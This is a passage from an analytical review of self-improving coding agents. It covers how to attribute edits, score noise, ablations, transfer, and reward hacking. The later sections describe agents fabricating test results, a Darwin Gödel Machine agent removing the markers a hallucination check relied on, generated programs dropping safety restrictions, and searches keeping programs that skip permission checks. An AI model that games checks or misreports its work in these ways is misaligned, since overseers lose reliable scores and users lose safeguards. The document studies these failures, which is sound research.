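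Ahmed and colleagues state that their analysis does not estimate the effect of individual revisions. Each task has only one run, and its revisions accumulate and interact. Progress after a revision therefore doesn't establish that the revision caused the progress.

### Copying between lineages

SelfSearch lets agents edit themselves without benchmark tasks or scores. An agent reads records of earlier self-edits, including the model's reasoning, tool calls, their results, and the code before and after each edit. It then chooses a problem to fix and writes the next version of itself.

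Two lineages, which Yang and colleagues call capability and adaptive, evolve side by side for ten generations. The capability lineage is instructed to build missing capabilities, and the adaptive lineage to get better at changing its approach when something goes wrong. At each generation, both receive the two records from the previous generation, so an agent can learn from the other lineage.

In the run that used GPT-5.6 Sol for editing, the lineages exchanged tools:

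```
             generation 6             generation 7
capability   text search         →    trajectory reader
adaptive     trajectory reader   →    text search
```

The trajectory reader is a tool for inspecting long logs. In generation 7, the adaptive agent used it to read the capability agent's record, then copied the text-search code and its tests.

A tree of parents would show two unconnected lines. A diff of the adaptive agent in generation 7 would show the text search as new code, although another agent had written it one generation earlier. The log shows the copying because the agent had to open the other agent's record first. Influence is harder to trace in Meta Agent Search, where every prompt contains the entire archive.

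Yang and colleagues list seven features that appear under the same name in both GPT lineages, each at least one generation later in the second. They say only that such repetitions may reflect copying, and this caution is justified. For example, the adaptive lineage added a procedure for revising plans in generation 1, and the capability lineage added one in generation 3. In generation 3, the agents received only the records from generation 2, so the capability agent could not have read the original edit in those records. It could have found the procedure in the adaptive agent's saved source code, or written its own. The feature list doesn't show which happened, but the log might.

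The researchers also influenced the edits. During pilot runs, they refined parts of the search prompts based on the agents' logs and code changes. The final DeepSeek prompt, for example, instructs agents to check the exact form in which a model will call a new tool. If an agent runs this check, a reader who hasn't seen the prompt might think the agent came up with the idea itself.

Yang and colleagues follow the tools into later use as well. They ran the final agents on 269 tasks from three benchmarks, with the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna as the model. The GPT capability agent used these tools:

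| Tool | Share of tasks on which the agent used it |
|---|---|
| Exact-text replacement | 76.6% |
| Line-range viewing | 38.7% |
| Text search | 7.8% |
| Character-range viewing | 0.4% |
| Trajectory reader | 0% |

The trajectory reader helped agents read the records of earlier edits, but neither GPT agent used it on the benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the capability agent solved 49 (55.1%) and the starting agent solved 39 (43.8%). The capability agent used text search, another tool, on only three tasks, so the tool itself can account for at most three of the ten extra successes.

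The value of the records is less certain. Yang and colleagues repeated the search without giving agents the earlier records. On 120 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the two final agents' average score was 2.1 percentage points lower with the GPT models (two and a half tasks per agent) and 2.9 points lower with DeepSeek (three and a half tasks per agent). These differences come from one search in each setting.

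### Whether a stated reason is evidence of the cause

Models often generate explanations for their edits, but an explanation can be factually correct without being what led to the edit. The actual reason for an edit can also be mistaken.

Organon has an example of an agent trying a change for a mistaken reason. On the contest problem AHC016, the agent gave some work to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which its list of models described as suited to difficult reasoning. After ten candidates, it found no improvement in quality, and a batch had taken 45 minutes instead of 20. It switched back, noting that "the stronger model buys no quality here". According to Ahmed and colleagues, independent evaluations rank that model below the default one. The agent was probably wrong to call the model stronger, but that belief still plausibly explains why it tried it.

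A stated reason is better evidence when the system uses it to produce the edit. In the DGM, the parent receives o1's proposal as its task. If the proposal had described a different feature, the parent would probably have written different code, so the proposal is part of the cause.

It is much less clear that the failed task prompted o1's proposal, since He found the same suggestion, to edit a range of lines, after three different failures. SelfSearch is another reason for doubt. Its starting agent is adapted from the DGM's and replaces whole files in the same basic way. The GPT capability lineage added exact-text replacement in generation 1 and line-range viewing in generation 2, although it was given no failed benchmark tasks. The DGM's winning lineage has the same two features.

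The comparison isn't exact, because the systems used different models and SelfSearch's agents could read about earlier difficulties with editing. But the clumsy starting tool is a likely common cause. The models may also have known the standard solutions, since Yang and colleagues note that several of their agents' tools resemble published designs for coding agents. So o1 could have described a Django failure accurately and still proposed a change it would also have proposed after many other failures.

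Researchers could test this by repeating the diagnosis many times with the original log and many times with a log from an unrelated failure. If o1 proposed line editing equally often with either log, the details of the original failure would explain little about why it made that proposal. The test would require the saved prompt and access to the same version of o1.

Some stated reasons are easier to check. In Organon's run on packing 26 circles into a square, the agent claimed that its best program did not reliably reproduce its result, because the program's behaviour depended on elapsed time. The recorded sum of the circles' radii was 2.628570, but two reruns gave 2.627558 and 2.628678. The agent then saved the best arrangement as a list of coordinates and gave it to every worker. After 17 attempts with almost no progress, the next batch reached 2.635024.

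The reruns support the agent's diagnosis, and the timing suggests that saving the coordinates helped, perhaps by giving the worker a better starting point. But the saved coordinates can't fully explain the success, because 12 attempts that only adjusted the circles' positions returned the saved arrangement unchanged. The successful attempt changed which circles touched each other.

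## Whether a change helped: noise, selection and attribution

A complete log can establish why an agent gained a feature, but not that the feature made the agent better. "The change helped" can mean four different things, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The child outscored its parent | Both scores and the number of tasks, preferably with the result of each task |
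| The edit caused the gain | The same agent with and without the edit, tested repeatedly on the same tasks |
| The gain carries over | Both versions tested on tasks or models that the search did not use |
| The edit made later improvement easier | Many further edits by each version, including the ones that failed |

A lineage tree with scores covers only the comparison between child and parent. Most published claims about self-improving agents go further than that.

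### How much one score can vary

If an agent solves each task with probability *p*, and the tasks are independent, its score on *n* tasks has a standard error of

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At a 50% success rate, the standard error is about 6.5 percentage points on 60 tasks and 3.5 points on 200. A comparison between two agents includes the errors of both, so the standard error of the difference is about 9.1 points on 60 tasks and 5.0 on 200. A child would have to solve 11 more tasks out of 60 than its parent to be two standard errors ahead.

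The formula treats the tasks as a random sample and estimates how the agent would do on other tasks like them. The noise is smaller if we only want to know which agent does better on these tasks. Suppose an agent always solves 20 of the 60, never solves another 20, and solves each of the other 20 half the time. Its average score is still 50%, but its scores on repeated tests would have a standard deviation of only 3.7 points.

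Results for each task make the comparison more precise still. Suppose a child solves seven more tasks than its parent. If the edit had no effect, and each changed result was equally likely to go either way, the child would gain seven tasks and lose none, or the reverse, in about one of every 64 comparisons with seven changed results. If the child instead gained 12 tasks and lost five, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about once in seven. Both cases look the same in an archive that stores only percentages.

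### Why the highest score is usually too high

A run that reports its best agent has the same bias as STOP's choice among candidates, because the agent with the highest of many noisy scores was probably lucky as well as good. In the DGM's Polyglot run, the best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only 30.7% when Zhang and colleagues tested it on the full 225-task benchmark. The starting agent scored about the same on both (14.0% and 14.2%), so the gain shrank by almost a third, from 24.0 points to 16.5.

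The starting agent's two scores suggest that the 50 tasks were not easier in general. Luck could explain the whole drop, since the best score among five agents with a true solve rate of 30.7% would average about 38% on 50 tasks. But the search also based its edits on failures on those tasks, so the agent may have become better at those tasks specifically. Retesting it several times on the same 50 tasks would help to separate the two explanations, because its score would fall towards 31% if it had been lucky but stay near 38% if it had adapted to the tasks.

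The 50.0% on SWE-bench is also the best score of a run. It is probably less inflated, because a score on 200 tasks is less noisy and few agents qualified for the longer test. Zhang and colleagues did not publish a matching score on the full benchmark, so how much it is inflated is unknown.

### The ablations of the Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues compared the DGM with three reduced versions of itself:

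| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Greedy: always branches from the highest scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No self-improvement: the starting agent does all the editing | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: the newest working agent edits itself | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Starting agent, before any edits | 20.0% | 14.0% |

Without the archive, 80 attempts produced almost no gain on SWE-bench and none on Polyglot. The other two versions improved substantially but finished 10 or 11 points behind the full system on SWE-bench.

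The paper's table gives no task counts. On SWE-bench, 39.0% and 23.0% match 78 and 46 tasks out of 200, but 39.7% doesn't match a whole number of tasks out of 200 or 60. It could be 79 of 199 or 23 of 58, for example, if some tests failed to run. A score from 58 tasks would be almost twice as noisy as one from 199.

If the agents did attempt 200 tasks, the 11-point gap between the full system and the one without self-improvement is about 2.2 standard errors, and the 27-point gap for the archive is about 5.8. These figures account only for the choice of tasks. A second run of the same search might find different edits and produce a better or worse agent.

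Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, separate these two sources of variation:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{score}) = \sigma^2 + \tau^2$$

Here σ is the noise from retesting one finished agent, and τ is the spread in true quality between the agents that separate runs produce. Comparing two finished agents involves only σ. An ablation compares two search methods, so it also involves τ, and a single run of each method isn't enough to estimate τ.

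The only repeated DGM runs are on Polyglot, where three runs had a mean of 40.7% and a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If all three used the same 50 tasks, the only scores that fit are 38%, 42% and 42%, and the published run would be the lowest. So there is no sign that the researchers picked a lucky run to publish.

But three runs are too few to measure the spread well. If scores are normally distributed, a standard deviation of 2.3 from three values is compatible with a true value from about 1.2 to 14.5. The spread on SWE-bench could also differ, because the Polyglot runs used o3-mini to solve the tasks, not Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each of the three scores is the highest of its run, so averaging them doesn't remove the upward bias from selecting the best result. Their mean of 40.7% is ten points above the published agent's score on the full benchmark.

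The strength of the SWE-bench comparison therefore depends on how much scores vary between single runs, which is unknown. An 11-point gap is more than two standard errors if the standard deviation of single-run scores is below about 3.9 points. For the 27-point gap, the limit is about 9.5 points. Zeng and colleagues measured this variation for seven other self-improvement methods and found typical values from 1.7 to 4.1 points, depending on the benchmark.

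It is therefore fairly certain that the archive helps, and likely but less certain that self-improvement and non-greedy selection do. The four versions finish in the same order on both benchmarks, which adds some support. If the standard deviation were 4.1 points, reliably detecting an 11-point gap would take about three runs of each version, according to Zeng and colleagues' formula. Running the full DGM and the version without self-improvement that many times would cost about $96,000.

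Later work often repeats the same numbers, which can make them look better supported than they are. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026), for instance, reprints the ablations and states that it did not rerun the DGM.

The runs also had unequal budgets. The full DGM cost about $22,000, and the versions without self-improvement or without the archive cost about $10,000 each. Part of the difference arose because better agents get longer tests and cost more to run. Zhang and colleagues argue that a method that keeps improving is preferable to a cheaper one that stagnates, and report that the gains without self-improvement tapered off early. If so, the extra money would not have closed the gap. Spending it on a second run and keeping the better result would add only about two points on average, assuming a standard deviation of four points.

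A later experiment found a much smaller benefit from letting the editor improve. In SelfSearch, Yang and colleagues kept the starting agent as the editor for the whole search, while its edits still accumulated in the agents it was changing. The final agents' average success on SWE-bench Verified was lower than when the editor could improve, by 1.7 points with the GPT models and 2.9 points with DeepSeek, or about 2 and 3.5 tasks out of 120. One of the two GPT lineages did slightly better with the fixed editor. Newer models may edit well enough with a basic tool that a better one adds little. The two systems also choose their edits differently, which may explain part of the difference in benefit.

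### Transfer to other models and benchmarks

A gain that survives a change of model or benchmark is unlikely to come from luck on the original tasks. Zhang and colleagues tested the best agent from each run in both ways:

| Agent evolved on | Tested on | Model | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
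| SWE-bench | Polyglot | As in the Polyglot run | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | As in the SWE-bench run | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The agent evolved on SWE-bench transferred well. It gained 40.5 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is far too large a gain to be noise. On Polyglot, which its search had never used, it gained 14.7 points, nearly as much as the 16.5 points gained by the agent evolved on Polyglot.

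The agent evolved on Polyglot transferred poorly. Its gains with the two Claude models are about three tasks out of 225, which is well within the noise. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless describe them as evidence that the improvements generalise across models. The agent's 4.5-point gain on SWE-bench is only about one standard error.

A possible reason is that the Polyglot edits fixed problems with tool use that o3-mini had and Claude didn't. Claude 3.5 Sonnet already scored 32.0% with the unedited starting scaffold, slightly more than o3-mini reached with the best evolved scaffold.

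The jump with Claude 3.7 Sonnet also depends on a weak starting point. In the starting scaffold, Claude 3.7 scored 19.0%, slightly below the older Claude 3.5's 20.0%, so the scaffold was probably limiting its performance. The evolved scaffold removed much of that limitation. Whether it gets more from Claude 3.7 than a good human-designed scaffold would can only be tested by running both with that model on the same tasks.

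Zhang and colleagues also ran the DGM on Polyglot's Python tasks alone. The resulting agent did slightly better on Python than the agent evolved on all the languages, and worse on the others. In those other languages, it still clearly beat both the starting agent and Aider, a coding agent that people had developed over a year. This is better evidence of general usefulness than the results of changing the model on Polyglot, because the search had not used tasks in those languages.

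*Mendel Gödel Machine* gives a more recent example of transfer between models. Its agents evolved on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks with a Qwen model and then ran on two DeepSeek models. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the starting scaffold scored 45.0% and the evolved one 75.0%. With the smaller V4-Flash, the scores were 50.0% and 66.7%. The starting scaffold again did no better with the stronger model. The paper also reports 96.9% on the full Polyglot benchmark with V4-Pro, but it doesn't report the starting scaffold's score with that model, so the figure doesn't show how much the evolved scaffold contributed.

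### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

An edit might leave an agent's score unchanged but still improve its descendants, for example by giving them a tool for reading long logs. An edit can also raise the score but leave the code so tangled that later edits fail. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) call this gap between an agent's score and its potential for further improvement the Metaproductivity-Performance Mismatch. Their system, HGM, therefore chooses parents by the results of their whole clades, meaning each agent and its descendants.

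They define an agent's clade-level metaproductivity (CMP) as

$$CMP_\pi(T, a) = E\left[\max_{a' \in C(T_B, a)} U(a')\right]$$

Here *T* is the current tree, *a* is the agent and π is the rule that runs the search. *T_B* is the tree when the budget runs out, *C*(*T_B*, *a*) is the agent's clade in that final tree, and *U* is an agent's true success rate. In words, CMP is how good the best member of the clade can be expected to be at the end of the search if the system edits agent *a* next. (This version of the formula assumes that the search can identify the best agent correctly.)

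Nobody can observe this value during a run, so HGM estimates it from the results so far:

$$\widehat{CMP}(a) = \frac{\text{tasks solved by the clade}}{\text{tasks attempted by the clade}}$$

Suppose agent A solved six of ten tasks, and its two children solved three and two of ten. The clade's estimate pools these results, giving 11 out of 30, or 37%. Agent B solved four of ten, but its children solved six and seven, so its clade's estimate is 17 out of 30, or 57%. A rule based only on each agent's own score ranks A above B, whereas HGM is more likely to choose B.

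The estimate is an average, although the definition concerns the best agent. If one agent in a clade solves 80% of tasks and the other nine each solve 20%, equal testing gives an estimate of 26%, lower than that of a clade whose agents all solve 40%. HGM reduces this problem by testing high scorers more often. If the 80% agent received half of the tests, the estimate would rise to 50%.

HGM separates testing from editing. The DGM puts each new working agent through a fixed set of tasks, so it keeps testing even an agent that has failed nine in a row. HGM decides after each task whether to make a new agent or test an existing one again. This saves money but makes the record harder to read, because two agents may have attempted different tasks.

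HGM is also less likely to choose its final agent because of a few lucky results. It estimates a range of plausible success rates for each agent and returns the agent whose range has the highest low end. For example, an agent that solved seven of ten tasks has a higher success rate than one that solved 36 of 60. But if the low end is the fifth percentile, the first agent's is about 44% and the second's is about 49%, so HGM would return the second.

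Wang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, a system with access to every agent's true CMP could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The setting assumes that only the final agent matters, tests are repeatable, searching for proofs uses none of the budget, and each edit uses one unit of it. The real HGM has only an estimate of CMP, so the theorem gives a reason to try the method but doesn't guarantee that it makes good choices.

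The evidence for the mismatch is how well each measure correlates with metaproductivity. HGM's clade estimate reaches 0.78 and 0.63 on the two benchmarks, while the score-based measures that guide the DGM and SICA range from 0.27 to 0.44. Even a correlation of 0.44 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in metaproductivity. These weak correlations are compatible with He's finding that most of a parent's advantage passes to its children. Children inherit their parent's working code, so a good parent tends to have good children, but that is little help in predicting which line will improve most over many edits.

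On the 60-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, HGM's best agent solved 34 tasks (56.67%). The best agents from the DGM and SICA runs solved 32 (53.33%) and 30 (50%), though not necessarily in that order, so HGM led the runner-up by only two tasks. Its efficiency is more striking, as Wang and colleagues report that it used 2.38 times less computing time. SICA's score is a poor measure of the method because the run hit repeated errors after using 45% of its budget.

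Wang and colleagues also took an agent evolved with GPT-5 mini on SWE-bench Verified and tested it with GPT-5 on SWE-bench Lite, another selection of tasks from the original SWE-bench. The agent matched the best officially checked result for a human-designed agent. Transfer was weaker in the *Mendel Gödel Machine* experiments, where HGM's agent did slightly worse than its starting agent on SWE-bench Pro. If the subset of Pro tasks used had 60 tasks, the drop is only about two, so it may be noise.

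A high clade estimate is not evidence that the first agent's edit caused the later success. If a great-grandchild gains a useful tool, its results raise the estimate of every ancestor, including any whose own edits did nothing. HGM uses the estimate to decide where to search next, which doesn't require identifying the edit that caused the improvement.

### Tests that isolate an edit

The most direct way to test an edit is to undo it in the finished agent, change nothing else, and run both versions on the same tasks. For the DGM's winning lineage, this would require six reduced agents, one for each edit. If a later edit depends on an earlier one, as comparing patches depends on generating several, undoing the earlier edit measures the value of both together. Adding each edit alone to the starting agent would help reveal such cases. Testing every combination of the six edits would take 64 agents.

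A single pass over the tasks would often be too noisy to show whether an edit helped. Suppose each version solves about a third of the tasks half the time, and the other tasks always give the same result. Detecting a difference of five percentage points with 80% reliability would then take about 520 attempts per version, or about three passes over 200 tasks. At the DGM's estimated price of $350 for 60 tasks, running both versions to test one edit would cost about $7,000.

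Researchers learn different things by repeating a test, a proposed change or a whole search. Retesting a parent and child shows whether that child is better than its parent. Giving the parent the same proposal ten times and testing all ten children shows whether the proposal usually helps, since one implementation may work and another may fail. Rerunning the whole search shows whether the method reliably produces good agents.

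Retesting an agent on the tasks that guided the search cannot show how well it would do on other tasks. *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (2026) warns that repeated adaptation to one validation signal can make later updates look like improvements when they are not. *SEAGym* (2026) provides a test environment with separate tasks for making updates, checking them, and measuring transfer to similar and different problems. It also replays earlier tasks to check whether an update has made the agent lose an ability it had.

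Comparing agents at equal compute is especially important for edits that add attempts. Three of the DGM's six winning edits concern retries or choosing between patches. If an agent solves a task on 30% of attempts, three independent attempts contain at least one correct solution 66% of the time. A perfect method of choosing the right patch would more than double the score without making any single attempt better. The gain is usually smaller because attempts tend to fail in similar ways and choosing by tests sometimes selects the wrong patch. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) cites an analysis of 34 ways of spending extra compute on reasoning, in which the largest gain was 7.1 points, for roughly 20 times the compute. A fair baseline for the DGM's best agent would be the starting agent with three attempts per task and a simple way of choosing between them.

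The hardest claim to test is that an edit made later improvement easier. Researchers would have to let the parent and child each make many further edits, using the same kind of evidence and the same budget, and count how many succeed. Telling a 40% success rate from a 60% one with 80% reliability takes about 94 edits from each agent. At $350 for each 60-task test, testing the edits from both agents would cost roughly $66,000, or three times the cost of the original DGM run.

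### Repeated runs and simple baselines

Zeng and colleagues carried out the largest study of this kind, with 1,030 separate runs of seven methods, usually eight for each combination of method, model and benchmark. The methods change prompts, written skills, memories or whole scaffolds. The results show how hard such measurements are, but they don't directly test the DGM, SICA or HGM, which the study did not include.

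The study also surveyed 171 published results from nine papers on self-improving agents. The median lead of a new method over its strongest competitor was 3.4 points. None of the results included a variance estimate, and only six averaged more than one run of the search. Zeng and colleagues calculate that confirming a lead of that size takes about five runs per method on SpreadsheetBench, a set of spreadsheet tasks, and 23 on Terminal-Bench. With one run each on Terminal-Bench, the best of four methods ranked first only 33% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess.

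They then tested whether common selection rules could find the better of two single edits. They collected 100 candidate skills, which are written instructions for the agent, and tested each one repeatedly to establish its quality. Comparing one test run per skill identified the better one 49.7% of the time, and three kinds of language-model judge did so between 45% and 49% of the time. Some skills were still better than others. In a separate pool of 100, the best skill for each task scored a little over three points higher than luck alone would produce. The models had proposed useful changes, but the scores were too noisy to identify them.

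This is a serious problem for any system that keeps only the highest scorer. The DGM is less exposed because it keeps nearly every working agent, so one unlucky score doesn't end a line of descent. Edits to a scaffold can also have larger effects than a paragraph of advice. But in He's analysis the average DGM child improved on its parent by 1.1 points, so the effects of most single edits in that run are probably too small to judge from one test.

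As a simple baseline, Zeng and colleagues also searched the evolved instructions for the one rule that seemed most responsible for a gain, and added only that sentence to the original agent. Across 27 combinations of model and benchmark with reported gains above three points, this recovered a median of 90% of the gain. The added sentence typically helped the agent exploit a quirk of the scoring, such as a grader that accepted only one answer format. After the researchers repaired the evaluations, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

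*Predict Before You Modify* (2026), which adds a model that predicts the effect of an edit to the Hyperagents system, also tests a simple baseline in which the system revises every draft once. The paper scores each coding run by the average of all its descendants over 40 generations, including those that solve nothing, to avoid the inflation that comes from reporting only the best agent. The median run rose from 17.0% to 29.5% when the system used the predictions selectively. Hyperagents reached 29.25% with the revision alone and 36.5% with both the revision and the predictions. The predictions therefore seem to help, but a comparison with only the unmodified system would have hidden how much a second draft can achieve.

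Some recent papers report results in more useful detail. *AgentStream* (2026) gives separate results for three orderings of the same tasks and marks every score that falls below the unmodified agent's. *FreeEvolve* (2026) reports an average gain of 13.6 points on held-out tests. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, its agent scored highest when a task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, but its average score was lower than that of GEPA, a competing method. Reporting only one of these measures would have hidden that they rank the two methods differently.

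### Flaws in SWE-bench Verified

All these tests rely on the benchmark marking answers correctly. An audit that OpenAI published in February 2026 contradicts Zhang and colleagues' description of SWE-bench Verified as a set in which every task is solvable. Of the benchmark's 500 tasks, OpenAI examined 138 that models often failed. It found that at least 59.4% of these, or about 82 tasks, had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. In September 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed".

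Faulty tests are unlikely to explain the score differences in the DGM's ablations, since every version faced the same tasks. If 33 of the 200 tasks were impossible, for example, the full system would have solved 60% of the rest and the version without self-improvement 47%, a slightly wider gap than across all 200.

However, they could have misdirected the search. If an agent had fixed a bug but a faulty test had rejected the fix, o1 would have searched the log for a weakness the agent didn't have.

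Problems that a model saw in training create a different bias. A model that remembers part of a published fix still has to put it in the right file, so a better editing tool could raise its score more on old bugs than on new ones. Zhang and colleagues chose Polyglot partly because models are less likely to have trained on it, so the SWE-bench agent's gain on Polyglot is better evidence of general improvement than its score on SWE-bench.

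## High scores that did not mean improvement

A faulty test that rejects a correct fix makes an agent look worse than it is. Flaws that make an agent look better are more harmful in a self-improving system, because the search can find them and build on them. Reward hacking means raising the measured score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Luck also inflates scores, but a lucky agent will probably score lower when tested again, while a hack can produce the same false score every time.

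### How selection keeps a hack

Reward hacking doesn't require intent to cheat. A model proposes many edits, a few happen to exploit a fault in the scoring, and the loop selects for the highest scores.

Suppose two agents without children each solve 30% of their tasks, but a fault credits one of them with 60%. The DGM's rule for choosing parents gives that agent a weight of about 0.73 and the other 0.12, so the search picks it about six times as often. Its children start from the same code and usually inherit the false credit. If a child solves 35% of its tasks but no longer triggers the fault, it will score far below its parent's recorded 60% even though it is the better agent.

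*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that one inflated score can dominate parent selection until the rest of the search is meaningless. In the paper's system, called Vesper, a second agent reads each program after it is scored, and any program it flags cannot become a parent.

Zelikman and colleagues saw this kind of selection in STOP. When they did not strictly enforce the limits on model calls and scoring, most early programs still kept within them. But the programs that exceeded the limits performed better, so the improver tended to select them.

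Longer searches can make the problem worse. An earlier study in the appendix to *SpecBench* (2026) measured how often agents raised their score on an easy-to-run test without improving performance on the real task, which is known as reward hacking. This happened in 73.8% of attempts to speed up low-level routines for graphics chips and 46.8% of attempts at contest algorithms. The rate rose from 26.4% after 10 optimisation steps to 57.8% after 100. These agents were optimising other programs rather than their own scaffolds, but they faced the same pressure to raise a score.

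### Flaws in the scoring code

On STOP's parity problem, a generated program returned its predictions in an arrangement that the scoring code did not expect, and the scoring code calculated an accuracy of over 1000% instead of reporting an error. That score was obviously wrong, but if the same fault had produced 85%, it could have passed for an excellent result.

Users of AlphaEvolve often run into such flaws. One person interviewed for *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* found that the system had changed what "length" meant for a list. The AlphaEvolve team gave a reviewing model a list of common loopholes to look for before each search. The model caught many of them, but new ones still appeared during the searches.

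In mathematics, a high score may come from a flawed approximation in the check. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* describes checks that tested a condition only at separate points when it had to hold everywhere, and others that relied on a cheap language model's unreliable answers. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) reports AlphaEvolve scores that looked perfect but came from weak tests or a scoring defect.

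Generated programs can also drop safety restrictions. In a separate STOP test with 10,000 generated improvers per model, 0.42% of GPT-4's and 0.12% of GPT-3.5's did so, and a warning did not reduce these rates. The typical reason in the model's comments was efficiency. Even a low rate matters in a search that generates many programs. At 0.42% per program, there is about a 65% chance that at least one of 250 programs will drop the restriction.

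### The Darwin Gödel Machine's hallucination experiment

The most fully described case comes from a separate DGM run meant to fix a fault in the agents. In very long conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote a tool call and its result as ordinary text without calling the tool. In one printed example, the model had run no tests but reported that six Django tests passed in a thousandth of a second, and explained why they were so fast. Sakana AI notes that the invented log became part of the text the model read, so the model later treated its code as tested.

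Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM for 150 iterations to try to stop agents from inventing tool output. They tested each agent on only three SWE-bench tasks, reasoning that an agent that invented tool output on one task would probably do so on others. On each task, an agent could earn up to one point for not inventing tool output. If it invented none, it could earn up to one more point for using tools in every call to Claude. The final score was the average over the three tasks, so the maximum was 2.0.

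To detect invented tool output, the researchers had the agent's code add markers to the log whenever a tool really ran. The checking code then searched the text Claude wrote for those markers, which showed that Claude had imitated a tool result if they appeared there. The researchers hid the checking code from the agents and told them not to change the markers.

The two highest-scoring agents were very different:

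| | Node 96 | Node 114 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 1.67 | 2.0 |
| Edits | Better logging of tool use, then several attempts to stop or remove invented output | Two edits, the second of which removed the markers |
| Result | Partly solved the problem | Did not solve the problem |

One approach in node 96's lineage was to delete a claimed tool result if the tool had not run. This addresses part of the problem rather than just hiding the symptom, because much of the harm came from the model later reading its own false results.

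Node 114 got its perfect score because the check counted Claude's text as free of invented output whenever it contained no markers. Once the agent stopped adding markers to the log, the check could no longer detect invented output.

A reader who saw only the scores would have chosen the wrong agent. The tree shows that node 114 reached a perfect score after only two edits, which is a reason to look more closely but not evidence of a hack, since a good idea can also work quickly. The diff does show a hack, because the agent removed the markers that the check needed.

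The diff does not show why the model made the change. A comment in the new code describes it as a move to a structured format, so the model may have ignored the instruction while trying to tidy the log and disabled the check by accident. Sakana AI describes the change as cheating. The model's reason does not affect the search, because the score would be 2.0 either way.

### How much the agent should see

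Zhang and colleagues found that objective hacking, their term for reward hacking, was more frequent when the agents could see the checking functions, but they do not give rates. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI testing organisation METR, gives rates for a related comparison. OpenAI's o3 model hacked the reward in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks, and more than 43 times as often on another set where it could see the entire scoring function. METR suggests that seeing the function made it easier to bypass and drew the model's attention to that option. But the second set was also harder and used different scaffolds, so visibility may explain only part of the gap.

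These results support hiding the checking code from the agent while keeping it visible to the people reviewing the run. However, in STOP, the model made fewer substantial improvements when Zelikman and colleagues replaced the scoring code in the prompt with a plain English description. An agent needs a definition of success, and code is often the most precise way to give one.

Hiding the code also did not prevent node 114's exploit. The instruction to leave the markers alone revealed that they existed. Even without it, a search can find a flaw by chance and keep the agent that exploits it.

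Scores can be misleading even when the agent can't change the evaluator. In *Harmony Harness* (2026), the search could rewrite the whole scaffold but none of the files that scored it. Under one rule for accepting edits, the evolved scaffold scored 100 on all three measures on 30 secure-programming tasks, while the unedited scaffold had a combined score of 46.7. The paper treats the perfect result as reward hacking because the search had written details of those tasks into the scaffold. To evaluate its own method, the paper relies on tasks the search never saw, where the scores were 86.7 on one set and 66.7 on another.

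Hidden tests can reduce reward hacking as well as detect it. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-day run of AIDE², which keeps a rewrite of its research agent only after evaluating it on private data. The agent sees only a public score while working on a task. The system accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites. On a type of task not used for selection, the agent's reward-hacking rate fell from 55% to 32%. An agent developed by people had a rate of 39%.

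The system never measured reward hacking during the search. The private data may have discouraged it indirectly, since exploiting only the public score doesn't improve the private score. The fall in hacking comes from one lineage, so it doesn't show that hidden tests always have this effect, but it is a counterexample to the idea that more optimisation must bring more hacking.

### Failures that the score did not measure

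A score can also be accurate but omit something important. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this with small programs that need permission to act. The programs read data from user sessions, write files inside an allowed folder, use approved tools, or act on a user's consent. A language model repeatedly edits each program, usually to make it run more efficiently without breaking any permission rule.

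The test environment records every protected action separately from the program's own output, so a program cannot hide an unauthorised action. Refusing every request doesn't count as success. The model doing the editing never changes, so the experiments test how a search selects and keeps programs, not what happens when an agent rewrites its own editor.

In the consent tasks, the tests for the first three generations covered only half the categories. By the third generation, the programs edited for efficiency had cut costs by an average of 70.6%, but only 15.3% of the 72 selected programs were safe. In 60 of the 61 cases where an unsafe program replaced a safe one, the new program was also cheaper. Skipping a necessary permission check saves money, so a program that skips one looks like an improvement on tests that don't cover that check.

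From the fourth generation, the system used the full set of tests, but by the twelfth only a third of the programs were safe. When the current program and both proposed replacements failed the tests, the system kept running the current one because it had no rule for stopping a program that failed.

A second experiment used the open-source system OpenEvolve and three functions from the DGM's code. GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Sonnet 4.5 edited the programs. After eight iterations, the researchers introduced a new way for permission to lapse. In 22 of 48 histories, the search kept selecting the same unsafe program until iteration 100 because it ranked programs by scores from before the change. Each of those 22 archives also held a correct program.

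In one of these histories, a program from iteration 3 reused old permission decisions. Its stored score was about 0.108, but it would have scored zero under the new tests. The archive had correct programs from iterations 9 and 13, yet the search kept selecting the iteration 3 program.

All 22 unsafe histories were among the 24 that used GPT-5.6 Sol. Sonnet's programs were not reliably correct either, but they more often failed by refusing permitted actions.

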